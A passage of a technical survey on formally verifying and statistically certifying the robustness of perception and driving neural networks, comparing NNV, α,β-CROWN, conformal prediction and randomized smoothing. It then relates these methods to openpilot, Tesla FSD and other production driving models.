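| Contrast of the whole picture | 1 | 0.01: 82.5%; 0.02: 58.8%; 0.03: 38.1% |

The percentages for noise and brightness match whole numbers of pictures out of 36, so the results probably leave out four of the 40 pictures. Using interval arithmetic for the IoU lowers the share at the smallest noise level from 97.2 to 25.0 percent. Using plain intervals for the network as well lowers it to zero.

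The noise levels are tiny. The smallest in the table is about 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a tenth of one step in an 8-bit picture (0.0039), so a proof at that level covers no 8-bit picture except the original. A 12-bit camera like Tesla's has steps of 0.00024, so the same radius lets each value move by one step. The brightness proofs are more useful because they cover a uniform change of one or two 8-bit steps.

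The detector is least stable when the runway is far away, because a one-pixel error lowers IoU more when the box is small. A car's detector would have the same difficulty with distant pedestrians.

An IoU of 0.5 is also a weak requirement for a planner. A predicted box one metre wide can have an IoU of 0.5 with a true box two metres wide that extends past it on one side. A planner that widens the predicted box about its centre has to triple its width to be sure of covering the object. A car 1.8 metres wide could then take up 5.4 metres, which is wider than a lane. With an IoU of 0.9, the factor is only 1.22. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) derives such enlargement factors and compares them with those measured for YOLOv5s, a widely used detector, on simulated road scenes. The derivation concerns the geometry of boxes, so someone still has to prove that the network reaches the required IoU.

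A proof for a full-size detector would also have to cover each box's class and confidence score. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of the YOLOX detector on sonar images, defines a property that requires a box to keep its class and a confidence above a threshold under noise. It calls formal analysis of networks of this size infeasible in most cases with limited resources. Cohen and colleagues' network outputs only the four edges of one box, so it cannot miss the runway or report one that isn't there. They left YOLO detectors, and the step that deletes overlapping boxes, to future work.

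The aircraft system has a second network, which locates the corners of the runway inside the box. Cohen and colleagues cite Kouvaros and colleagues (2023), who verified such networks on every picture at a noise level of 10⁻⁸ but on none at 10⁻³. A standard 32-bit floating-point number close to 1 cannot record a change of 10⁻⁸. If a safety argument needs both networks to be right on every picture, the weaker proof limits the guarantee for the whole system.

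Later work on such networks, which locate chosen points on an object, allows more realistic changes to the image. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies networks that locate points on an aircraft when smaller objects cover parts of the picture. When the objects covered only background, the share of cases proved stayed fairly stable as more were added. When they overlapped the aircraft, the share fell rapidly. The overlapping case matters more for cars, because pedestrians often step out from behind parked vehicles.

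### Segmentation and the memory limit

In 2021 Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues extended set-based reachability, the method of the ImageStars work, to segmentation networks. Their tool, NNV, describes each set of possible values as a star:

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … , with linear limits on the α's

In a star, c is the original picture and each v is a direction in which it may change. A convolution turns one star exactly into another by transforming c and every v. An unstable ReLU adds another direction, and the tool solves small optimisation problems to find tight limits for these neurons. The 2021 work introduced a relaxed version that skips part of this optimisation.

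The relaxed version is faster but can prove fewer instances. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which presents the tool's latest version, compares both variants on 20 ACAS Xu instances. The ordinary variant proved ten, in 0.69 seconds each on average, and the relaxed variant proved one, in 0.30 seconds. On a small residual network for handwritten digits, another relaxed variant proved all 25 instances, even at a radius of 8/255.

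For segmentation, the natural measure of robustness is the percentage of pixels whose labels stay the same for every allowed picture. A car could use a map of which pixels are proved robust, because an unproved pixel in the sky matters less than one on the road ahead.

Deterministic tools have not produced these maps for networks of practical size. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN and NNV on three segmentation networks with 5.5 to 14.8 million parameters. Both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 48 GB of graphics memory and 512 GB of main memory. Several of the researchers also develop NNV, so inexperience with it is unlikely to explain its failure.

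A rough memory calculation shows why NNV fails. One of the three networks, BiSeNet, labels road scenes of 720 by 960 pixels, and the largest reported test on a single scene darkened 41,472 of those pixels. With three colours per pixel, the star has 124,416 directions. After the convolutions, each direction holds 2.1 million numbers in a layer with as many values as the input. At four bytes per number, that layer alone would need about a terabyte. Tumlin and colleagues, from the same laboratory, now say that exact verification is infeasible for high-dimensional segmentation, and they use statistical guarantees instead.

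### Steering, video and attention

Steering networks suit deterministic tools better, because they can be small and have only one output. The competition's taxiway controller is about as small as PilotNet, but its proofs varied only four numbers, while a proof about noise on PilotNet's input image would have to vary 39,600.

Safety usually depends on what the car does with the network's output, so some researchers verify the network together with the rules that use it. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) study systems in which a network extracts symbols from an input and a second component reasons about them with probabilities. In a car, the symbols might be "red light" and "pedestrian ahead", and the conclusion might be "brake". They apply the method to a safety property from autonomous driving. This kind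 of proof can still hold when a label changes, as long as the change doesn't affect the braking decision.

Tumlin and colleagues extended stars to short video clips, allowing every value in every frame to vary, and tested a classifier on four-frame clips of handwritten digits. At each radius of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, NNV3 verified seven of ten clips, taking about 36 seconds per clip, and left the other three unresolved. The network processes all four frames at once with three-dimensional filters, so it carries no memory from one step to the next. Tesla's cameras record four frames in about a ninth of a second. More frames and larger pictures add directions to the star, which increases memory use and running time.

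NNV3 does not support attention or networks that feed each output back in as the next input. Tesla's multi-camera networks use attention, and its 2022 lane network feeds its outputs back in. α,β-CROWN supports attention and has proofs on the competition's vision transformers, but those are very small.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can split on nonlinear functions other than the ReLU. For the products in attention, each split tightens the linear bounds. For example, if an attention weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the value it multiplies lies between −1 and 1, the best linear bounds on the product can be off by 0.1. Splitting the value's range at zero halves this error. A proof needs enough splits to bring the combined error below the margin, and a large transformer has very many such products.

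The largest transformers to which researchers have applied these methods are language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies one of the methods to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and chooses the next piece of text from 50,257 options. The property to be proved is that the chosen option keeps the highest score when the input changes slightly. The test used 50 text samples for each maximum size of change. Calculating how all 50,257 scores depend on the input is infeasible, so the method computes detailed bounds for only a few. GPT-2's size is a poor guide to what would be possible in a car, because a short text gives the network a short list of vectors, while the attention step in Tesla's 2021 network draws on patches from eight camera images.

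### Rounded weights

Cars often run networks with rounded weights, and a proof about the original network may not hold for the rounded one. Tumlin and colleagues address part of this problem by letting the weights vary as well as the inputs. They tested a digit classifier with five hidden layers and about 1.6 million parameters, letting every weight in one layer move by up to 0.2 percent of that layer's weight range, which corresponds to the rounding error of 8-bit weights. Using NNV3, they proved that the label stayed the same for 69 of 100 pictures, compared with 13 using an older method.

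The experiment varied one layer at a time, but a car's chip would round all of them. The tool does not yet model the 8-bit arithmetic that follows, which also rounds every intermediate sum.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a set of sampled results into a limit for the next one. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, applied it to segmentation. In its simplest form, the method has four steps for each picture:

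1. Choose a set of allowed changes and a probability distribution over it, for example one in which all changes are equally likely.
2. Run the network on some random samples, and record the average cₖ and the largest deviation τₖ of each output number yₖ.
3. Run it on m new samples and calculate one score for each, R = max over k of |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ.
4. Sort the scores and take one near the top, such as the second largest, as the limit L.

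The guarantee is that a new random sample will probably have all its outputs within τₖ · L of cₖ. A pixel counts as robust if its original class has the highest score for all outputs within these limits.

When the limit is the second largest of 8,000 scores, the guarantee has 99.9 percent coverage and 99.7 percent confidence. Coverage means that at least 99.9 percent of random changes keep all outputs within the limits. Confidence is the chance that the 8,000 samples produced a limit with that coverage. Suppose one change in a thousand exceeds some value. About eight of the 8,000 samples should then exceed it. The second-largest score can be lower than that value only if at most one sample exceeds it, and the chance of that is 0.3 percent.

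Each score is a maximum over all outputs, so the guarantee covers every pixel at once. If each pixel had a separate guarantee, the failure probabilities would add up. A 720 by 960 pixel image has 691,200 labels, so each pixel's failure probability would have to be below about 1.4 in a billion to reach 99.9 percent for the whole image.

In the simple form, one extreme output widens the limits for all the others. The NeurIPS method therefore trains a small network to imitate the large one, computes a deterministic set of outputs for the small network, and applies the statistical step only to the difference between the two. This worked for up to 8.3 million output numbers, but only a small part of the picture could change. The later method by Hashemi and colleagues drops the small network. It projects each output onto the region spanned by earlier samples and applies the statistical step to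 the remaining error, so the whole picture can vary.

| Network | Pictures | Parameters | Input values | Samples | Coverage | Confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet1 | lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.6 minutes |
| UNet2 | eye scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.8 minutes |
| BiSeNet | road scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 2.1 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.3 minutes |
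| HRNetV2 | street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | 921 | 99% | 99.7% | 3.5 minutes |

HRNetV2, the largest of the four networks, took the least time because its lower coverage required fewer samples and it was verified with the simple form of the method. The time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run and how many samples the guarantee needs.

Hashemi and colleagues also checked how conservative the guarantee is, using a million more samples for one BiSeNet road scene. The guaranteed ranges were nearly twice as wide as the ranges the samples covered. Only about three samples in a million fell outside the guaranteed ranges, although the guarantee allowed a thousand.

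This gives little information about deliberate attacks or rare harmful combinations of pixel values. Suppose a label changes only if 200 particular pixel values all lie in the upper half of their ranges. A random sample has a one in 2²⁰⁰ chance of meeting this condition, so no realistic number of samples would reveal it. An attacker who follows the slope of the network's output could find it within seconds. A deterministic verifier could not report a proof here, because a counterexample exists.

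The method can also be slower than a deterministic proof when the network is small. Tumlin and colleagues applied it to the competition's small YOLO detector, using 9,230 samples for 99.9 percent coverage and 99.9 percent confidence. They picked three of the 72 instances at random, each with a radius of 1/255, and obtained the guarantee for all three in 111 to 132 seconds. α,β-CROWN's deterministic proofs, which give a stronger guarantee, typically took two to seven seconds on the same benchmark.

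### Randomized smoothing on a full-size network

Randomized smoothing does cover attacks, but it changes the network. The method adds strong random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and gives every pixel the label that comes up most often. This vote is the smoothed network. If one label wins with a probability of at least τ under noise of standard deviation σ, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the vote:

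r = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.67. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. With a radius of 0.17 on a 0 to 1 scale, one pixel value could change by 43 steps out of 255 if the others stayed the same. If all 6.3 million of HRNetV2's input values changed equally, each could change by only about a sixtieth of a step.

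The guarantee covers every picture within the radius, including those an attacker chooses. Its only uncertainty comes from estimating the vote with a limited number of noisy copies, at a confidence level the user sets in advance. The method abstains on pixels whose vote is not clear enough.

Fischer and colleagues (2021) applied the method to segmentation as SegCertify. Anani and colleagues (2024) reduced abstentions with AdaptiveCertify, which can fall back on a coarser class when the exact one is uncertain. Hashemi and colleagues compare the published results of both methods for HRNetV2 on Cityscapes with conformal prediction at the same radii. The last three columns give the share of pixels without a guarantee, and the conformal figures are averages over 200 images.

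| Noise σ | Required share τ | Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

Conformal prediction and smoothing guarantee different things, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge, so the conformal figures in the last row, which look several hundred times better, can't be compared directly with the smoothing figures. Random samples from a region with 6.3 million dimensions almost always spread the change thinly over the whole picture. Even at the largest radius, a typical value moves by about a twelfth of an 8-bit step. Conformal prediction therefore shows that the original network tolerates very faint random noise, while smoothing shows that the smoothed network withstands the worst change of the same total size.

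### Guarantees about ordinary road pictures

Conformal prediction can also start from a collection of real pictures instead of random changes to one picture. A carmaker would run its detector on labelled road scenes, measure the errors, and enlarge the boxes until the average error is below a chosen level. The result holds for new pictures taken under the same conditions as the collection. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) develops this approach for detectors and notes that it applies to most commonly used models. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* applies a similar method to segmentation and needs only the probabilities that the network assigns to each pixel.

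A manufacturer could apply either method to a production model without revealing its weights. This kind of guarantee is about the errors that drivers would actually encounter, which local robustness doesn't address. But it is an average, so a detector can meet it while failing on most pictures of a rare type, such as wheelchair users at night. It also lapses when conditions change. If the collection contains no snow, the guarantee doesn't cover driving in snow.

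### The three results closest to a production model

**HRNetV2 with conformal prediction** comes closest in size to the networks that cars run. It has 65.9 million parameters, compared with 75 million in Tesla's 2022 lane network, and its input has about two thirds as many values as Tesla's eight cameras supply at one instant. It also labels real street scenes. However, its guarantee covers only random noise, at 99 percent coverage, which is much weaker than a proof. If every frame from a 36-frame-per-second camera were a fresh random draw, the guarantee would allow a failure about every three seconds. The network also performs only one task on one picture, with no memory and no merging of cameras.

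**HRNetV2 with randomized smoothing** has the same size and a stronger guarantee, since it covers the worst change within the radius. But the guarantee applies to a vote over noisy copies of each frame, so a car would have to run the network many times per frame, and Tesla's hardware left about ten milliseconds for a single network. The noise is also severe, with a standard deviation of at least a quarter of the full pixel range. Even in the better of the two versions, up to 28 percent of the pixels have no guarantee, and those may well include distant or partly hidden objects that a driver needs to see.

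**The runway detector** is the closest to the models cars run among networks with a deterministic proof, though Cohen and colleagues call it a toy model. It has more parameters than the one-task version of openpilot's Supercombo, which can hold 12.6 million. It has half as many input values as Supercombo, and all of them may vary. Its main weakness is that the allowed change is small. At a fifth of an 8-bit step, the share of cases proved has already fallen to 27.8 percent. It outputs a single box, compared with Supercombo's 6,609 numbers, and has six plain layers with no attention or recurrent unit.

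## 2023 to 2026: what cars run now

The detectors and segmentation networks in the verification papers have outputs with a fixed meaning, such as a box around a runway or a label for each pixel. Since 2023 some cars have been moving away from such outputs towards end-to-end driving models, which take in camera images and produce a path or a steering command. Whatever these models recognise along the way is represented inside the network by numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.

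### How perception lost its outputs

The release notes for version 11 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*, describe separate multi-camera video networks, an occupancy network and a planner. Version 11 brought these parts to highways, where the cars had previously used several older networks that each processed a single frame from a single camera. Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced the planning code for city streets, more than 300,000 lines of C++ by Tesla's count, with a network trained on video clips.

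When perception and planning are separate, engineers can require the perception network to report pedestrians and the planner to brake whenever a reported pedestrian is in the car's path. The planner's requirement is a rule about positions and speeds, much like the rules for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, so it can be written as a formula for a verifier to check. An end-to-end model produces no intermediate report, so engineers can only require the car to brake when the images show a pedestrian, and no formula over pixel values defines when they do.

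Local robustness is still easy to write down, because the output may be only two numbers, a curvature (the 1/r that PilotNet produced in 2016) and an acceleration. An engineer then has to decide how far the curvature may move. If it is off by Δκ for t seconds at speed v, the car drifts sideways by about

½ · v² · Δκ · t²

To keep the drift under 10 centimetres after one second at 30 metres per second, Δκ must stay below 0.00022 per metre. At 10 metres per second, the limit is 0.002 per metre, the curvature of a bend with a 500-metre radius. One limit for all speeds would be too strict in town or too loose on the highway. A network that ignored every pedestrian could pass this test because its output would be stable.

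Some makers still train separate perception networks. Xiaomi has built a model that generates driving video and has used it to produce more than 200,000 synthetic clips for training its perception models, according to a November 2026 Chinese news report from IT之家, *全新实景视图特斯拉 FSD v15 不再独有，小米汽车世界模型 2.0 实时渲染能力公开*.

### openpilot's two networks

comma.ai still publishes the network files that openpilot runs. The company says that more than 30,000 cars use its hardware and have driven about 415 million miles with it.

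openpilot no longer uses the single Supercombo network it ran in 2022. Until 2025, its model predicted the path a human would drive, and an optimiser with hand-tuned settings worked out how to get the car onto that path. comma.ai first moved the steering optimiser from the car into the training process. With *openpilot 0.10*, it removed that optimiser from training as well, and stopped using an optimiser to control speed in the optional Experimental mode.

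*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two networks that remain. The first, a FastViT, combines convolution with attention. It turns the images into features and also estimates lane lines, road edges, the car ahead and the car's own future path. The second, a small transformer, takes the features from the last two seconds, sampled five times a second, and outputs the desired curvature and acceleration.

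*openpilot 0.11*, the release notes for the 2026 version, states that the lane lines and road edges serve only for visualisation. Lane lines seem well suited to a proof because they have a clear meaning and a natural tolerance in centimetres. But a proof that they stay in place under noise would cover only what the driver sees on the screen, not the steering, which depends on the features.

Goff and colleagues deliberately restricted those features. They trained the steering network in a simulator that shifts real pictures to a new viewpoint, and the shifted pictures contain flaws that reveal how far the car has moved. To stop the network from using the flaws, they added random noise to the features during training until each set could carry only about 700 bits. The capacity of one noisy number is

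½ · log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

*comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an outsider's study of the software, reports 1,024 features. If the 700 bits are spread evenly over them, each feature carries about 0.68 bits, and the noise is about four fifths as large as the signal. A network that has learned to steer under that much noise may well tolerate worst-case changes to its features too, which would make it easier to verify the steering network on its own. *openpilot 0.11* presents a better simulator as an alternative to limiting the information in the features, so newer models may not have this limit.

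Replacing the recurrent unit with a two-second window also helps, because a proof no longer has to include a range of values for the memory. The new network reads ten sets of features. Older pictures cannot reach it directly but can still affect it indirectly, because Goff and colleagues define the policy over previous actions as well as pictures. The drawback is that both networks use attention, and the verification competition's examples of attention are very small.

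### How large openpilot's networks are

comma.ai gives the size of its standard model only as a ratio. In 2026 it announced a larger model with one billion parameters, 30 times as many as the latest model on the device itself. The standard model therefore has roughly 33 million. This is an estimate from two rounded figures, although anyone with the public files can count the parameters exactly. The 352.9 million that *Lao Siji* gives for the vision encoder cannot fit into a model of 33 million, so that figure probably describes the larger one.

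The billion-parameter model needs more hardware than comma.ai's standard device has. It requires about 100 times as many arithmetic operations as the old model. The device uses a phone chip, the Snapdragon 845, and comma.ai puts its power budget for computing at about 10 watts. To run the new model, owners add a desktop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory in the passenger footwell or under the seat. comma.ai scheduled the model for version 0.11.2, which came out in October 2026.

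The input size is less certain. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* lists two pictures, one from a narrow camera and one from a wide camera, each with 128 by 256 pixels in three channels. That makes 196,608 values, half as many as Supercombo took in. But *openpilot 0.11* gives the same dimensions for the pictures inside the training simulator, so the analysis's figures may come from there. If each camera still uses Supercombo's format of two frames with six planes each, the total is 786,432. The analysis is unreliable on some other points, such as listing the simulator's two-billion-parameter network as part of the shipped software, although that network never runs in a car.

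comma.ai's first two-camera model used a narrow picture that covered 30 degrees. In the smaller format, where that picture would be 256 pixels across, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres away would be about eight pixels wide, compared with less than one pixel in the competition's 52-pixel detector.

### Good predictions and bad driving

Goff and colleagues compared three ways of training the steering network. The first used only recordings of human drivers. The second let the network drive in the simulator that shifts real pictures, and the third let it drive in a simulator that generates new pictures with a neural network. They tested all three resulting networks in MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator, and on recorded drives.

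| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Average path error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Simulator with shifted pictures | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Simulator with generated pictures | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The network with the smallest error on recorded pictures drove worst. A driving network's output affects which picture it receives next, so small errors add up and take the car into positions that are not in the recordings of human driving. The network trained only on recordings had not been trained to recover from those positions.

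Local robustness also covers only pictures close to the recorded ones. A verifier could prove that the first network's steering hardly changes when each recording is slightly altered, and the car would still drift out of its lane. A more useful proof would show that the car returns to the lane from any nearby starting position, which would require a model of how the pictures change as the car moves. The competition's taxiway benchmark is a small step in that direction.

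comma.ai compared the two simulator-trained networks on the road over about two months with 500 users. Drivers had openpilot engaged for 52 percent of their distance with the network trained on generated pictures and 48 percent with the other. These figures measure how much drivers like a system, and drivers may like one that fails rarely but badly.

### Stopped cars and the limits around the network

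In openpilot's default Chill mode, conventional software still sets the car's speed from radar and the network's estimate of the car ahead. This estimate has a clear meaning, so a specification could refer to it, for example by requiring the network to detect a stopped car at any distance between 20 and 60 metres.

Such a proof would be valuable. *openpilot 0.10* describes better detection of stopped cars, especially on low-speed approaches. For this output, training ignored 78 percent of low-speed frames in earlier models and 52 percent in the new one. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into openpilot in September 2026, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven. The investigation has not established that the network caused any of the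 crashes.

openpilot's main protection against a wrong output is a separate microcontroller between the device and the car. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, it blocks all commands once the driver brakes, and it limits steering so that the car needs about 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. Its checks compare numbers with thresholds, so comma.ai can test them thoroughly at the boundaries. The design assumes that doing nothing is safe because the driver is watching. This works against a sudden wrong turn of the wheel, but a car that fails to brake for a stopped vehicle sends no forbidden command, and the microcontroller has nothing to block.

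### Tesla's versions 13 to 15

Since version 12, Tesla has described the size of its networks only relative to earlier ones. Version 13, released in late 2024, took in full-resolution video at 36 frames per second on cars with Tesla's newer AI4 computer. In summer 2025, Elon Musk wrote that Tesla was training a model with about ten times as many parameters, and version 14 followed in October. Reports describe a further tenfold increase for version 15. Blogs give parameter counts for these versions but don't trace them to a statement by Tesla.

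The two claimed tenfold increases come without a starting figure. The last total Tesla gave was about a billion parameters for all the networks in the car in 2022. Two tenfold increases from there would give 100 billion parameters, or 100 gigabytes at one byte each, more than twelve times the memory of the graphics card that comma.ai sells for its largest model. If the claims are accurate, they must start from a much smaller network.

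Version 15 began to reach cars on 21 November 2026. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that trackers of Tesla's fleet had found it only on Model Y cars with AI4. Cars with the 2019 computer run a reduced version called v14.3 Lite, and Tesla has not said whether they will get version 15. Tesla's cars therefore run at least two different networks at any one time, and a proof about one would not apply to the other. Musk says new cars will keep AI4 and the next computer, AI5, will go into Tesla's humanoid robot. The cars' networks will therefore have to stay small enough to run on AI4.

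Tesla's release notes, in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a new vision encoder, the part that turns images into features. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and uses it in customers' cars, its robotaxis and its robot. In the notes, Tesla credits the encoder with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions but does not say how large the encoder is.

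The notes also announce a new display, "replacing all of the explicit model signals". The old display drew the cars, lanes and objects the software had detected. The new one, Reality View, is a generated video of the surroundings from a virtual camera above the car, with arrows for planned turns and pins for parking places. Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces this video. Owners could compare the old display with the road, which gave them some evidence of what the car had detected. A generated video is harder to check, since a network can draw a plausible street without representing each object in it separately. Stating a formal property of what the video shows would also require a second network to recognise its contents. Tesla may still compute lanes and objects internally, for training or other functions.

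Musk says the display uses half of one of the AI4 computer's accelerators. He mentioned diffusion transformer layers when explaining the display's delay, in remarks quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). A diffusion model produces a picture by removing noise in steps, and a diffusion transformer uses attention at every step. His remark is about the display and may not apply to the layers that steer the car.

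Tesla publishes crash statistics as evidence of safety. Its October 2026 report for North America lists one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD engaged, about nine times the 660,164 miles for the average US driver. That is only about three times the 2,031,221 miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Nobody outside Tesla has audited the figures, and drivers choose when to engage FSD. Unlike any existing proof, the statistics cover the whole system on real roads, including the supervising driver, but they cannot identify which situations the network handles badly.

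### Large models that stay in the data centre

The largest driving models with published parameter counts do not run in cars. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters. It takes in video and outputs a chain of reasoning and a path. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes the family as teacher models, from which developers derive smaller ones for the vehicle. This is called distillation, and it trains a small network to imitate the large one's outputs. The small network has its own weights, so a proof about the teacher would not carry over to it.

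Memory alone is a good reason to keep such a model out of the car. NVIDIA lists its two parts at 8.2 and 2.3 billion parameters and asks for a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 21 gigabytes. Speed is another problem, because a language model reads its weights from memory again for each piece of text it writes. If the larger part, at one byte per parameter, wrote 20 pieces of text for each decision and made ten decisions a second, it would have to read about 1.6 terabytes per second, close to the limit of a top desktop graphics card.

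The successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. It processes images from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA lists paths, reasoning, answers to questions about the scene and "meta-actions" among its outputs, where a meta-action is a manoeuvre such as yielding, changing lanes or stopping. If a distilled model kept the meta-action output, a specification could treat it like a class label and require that "stop" not change under small disturbances. Proving that the car's path matches the chosen manoeuvre would be a separate task.

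openpilot uses its largest network in the same way. The simulator behind version 0.11 has two billion parameters and 48 layers, and comma.ai trained it on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. It generates the pictures on which the small steering network practises. Chinese makers draw the same line. XPeng said in April 2025 that it was training a 72-billion-parameter model in data centres, to distil smaller ones for its cars. Li Auto has put a fairly large model into the vehicle itself. It gave the size of the vision-language model that runs beside its driving network as 2.2 billion parameters.

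A small model can drive well in simulation. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only driving network with 68 million parameters that trains in less than a day on eight graphics processors. Its developers report that it beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator. The result is self-reported, and simulators contain fewer surprises than roads. Still, it makes it plausible that a production model could have tens of millions of parameters, like openpilot's standard one, rather than billions.

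| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot, standard model, 2026 | car | about 33 million | Estimated from comma.ai's ratio |
| openpilot, larger model, 2026 | car with added graphics card | 1 billion | Stated by maker |
| openpilot 0.11 simulator | data centre | 2 billion | Stated by maker |
| KE:SAI driving network | research | 68 million | Stated by maker, files public |
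| Alpamayo 1 | data centre | 10.5 billion | Stated by maker, files public |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | data centre | 32 billion | Stated by maker |
| XPeng teacher model, 2025 | data centre | 72 billion | Stated by maker |
| Li Auto vision-language model | car | 2.2 billion | Stated by maker |
| Tesla versions 12 to 15 | car | unknown | Ratios only |

### Cameras and computing power

Published hardware figures give a rough upper limit on how much computation a closed model can use. Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive, developed with NVIDIA, has ten cameras, five radar sensors, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a computer capable of up to 254 trillion operations per second, according to *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven, 2026). The first customers in California were due to get the system in December 2026. If each camera delivers 30 pictures a second, the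 computer has at most about 850 billion operations for each picture, about 28 times what VGG-16 needs for one small photograph. In practice fewer are available, because real programs use only part of a chip's peak speed and the radar and planner also use the computer.

This budget limits the number of operations, but networks within it can have very different parameter counts, because convolutions reuse their weights, unlike fully connected layers. The operation count is a better guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a network that does more arithmetic on each image usually has more neurons to bound.

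openpilot's device works within a tighter limit. Its driving model runs 20 times a second, so the model, the camera processing and the screen have to share the graphics processor within 50 milliseconds. comma.ai says that the added graphics card brings its device to about the computing power of Tesla's AI4, which is a competitor's estimate.

### What a verifier would need from a carmaker

Most driving models remain closed, as KE:SAI notes. To run a verifier on one, a research group would need its weights, layers, exact input format and arithmetic precision, and the meaning of its outputs. The table compares what is public for openpilot with what Tesla has announced about version 15.

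| What a verifier needs | openpilot | Tesla version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public ONNX files | Not public |
| Input to the network | Readable from the files | Not in the announcements |
| Layer types | FastViT and a small transformer | Diffusion transformer for the display, unknown for steering |
| Outputs | Curvature, acceleration, path, lane lines, road edges, car ahead | Planned path and generated video; others unknown |
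| Arithmetic | Runs on the graphics processor, which avoids 8-bit rounding | Not in the announcements |
| Definition of a failure | None for the network | "Critical intervention", without a definition |

Competition tools also read the ONNX format, so a verifier's developers could try openpilot's files without asking comma.ai. One obstacle is that the device does not run the ONNX file directly. Software called tinygrad first compiles it into programs for the phone's graphics processor and merges operations to save time, which can change how the results round. The other obstacle is the last row of the table, which is harder to fill because even comma.ai, which publishes everything else, has not written down which steering outputs would be wrong for a given set of pictures.

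## Whether the gap can close

Even if comma.ai wrote down which steering outputs count as wrong, a verifier would still have to bound a network with attention layers and about 33 million parameters. There are three main reasons to doubt that verifiers will be able to do this: the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron, bounds on single neurons can only get so tight, and the computation needs a lot of memory. Verifiers can work around all three problems, but only by sacrificing speed, accuracy or the strength of the proof.

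### Cases that double

Each split in branch and bound turns one case into two, so the cases form a tree, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. A tree with k levels of splits can have 2ᵏ cases at the bottom, and with 100,000 unstable neurons, the tree could in principle have 100,000 levels.

In practice the verifier stops splitting a branch once its bounds are tight enough for a proof, so the depth depends mostly on how loose the bounds are at the start. Suppose the guaranteed lower limit on a margin starts at −1 and every split raises it by 0.05. The verifier then needs 20 levels to reach zero, or about a million cases. If better bounds start at −0.5, it needs ten levels, or about a thousand cases. Halving the initial shortfall therefore cuts the work about a thousandfold. A graphics card a thousand times as fast would let the verifier search only about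 ten more levels in the same time.

Real trees are less regular, but the competition results are consistent with this. α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties of the CIFAR-100 networks within 100 seconds each, so it can only have examined a tiny share of the possible sign patterns.

Tools are also getting better at keeping the tree small. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou, 2025) reports that discarding regions that can't contain a counterexample removed 96 percent of the cases in some instances, equivalent to between four and five levels of splitting. *Learning to Split* trained a program to choose which neuron to split next. The program solved more instances than the built-in rules of the verifier Marabou, with the clearest gains on the harder ones.

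### How tight single-neuron bounds can get

Methods like CROWN bound each unstable ReLU with straight lines that depend only on the ReLU's own input. The tightest region these lines can enclose is a triangle, formed by the ReLU's two pieces and the line joining their ends. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best results any method of this type could achieve on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR.

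An attack gives an upper limit on the share of robust pictures, because any picture it breaks is not robust. A verifier gives a lower limit. Salman and colleagues found that the best possible triangle method barely narrowed the gap between these limits, which suggests that no triangle method can close it.

A network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, shows where the barrier comes from:
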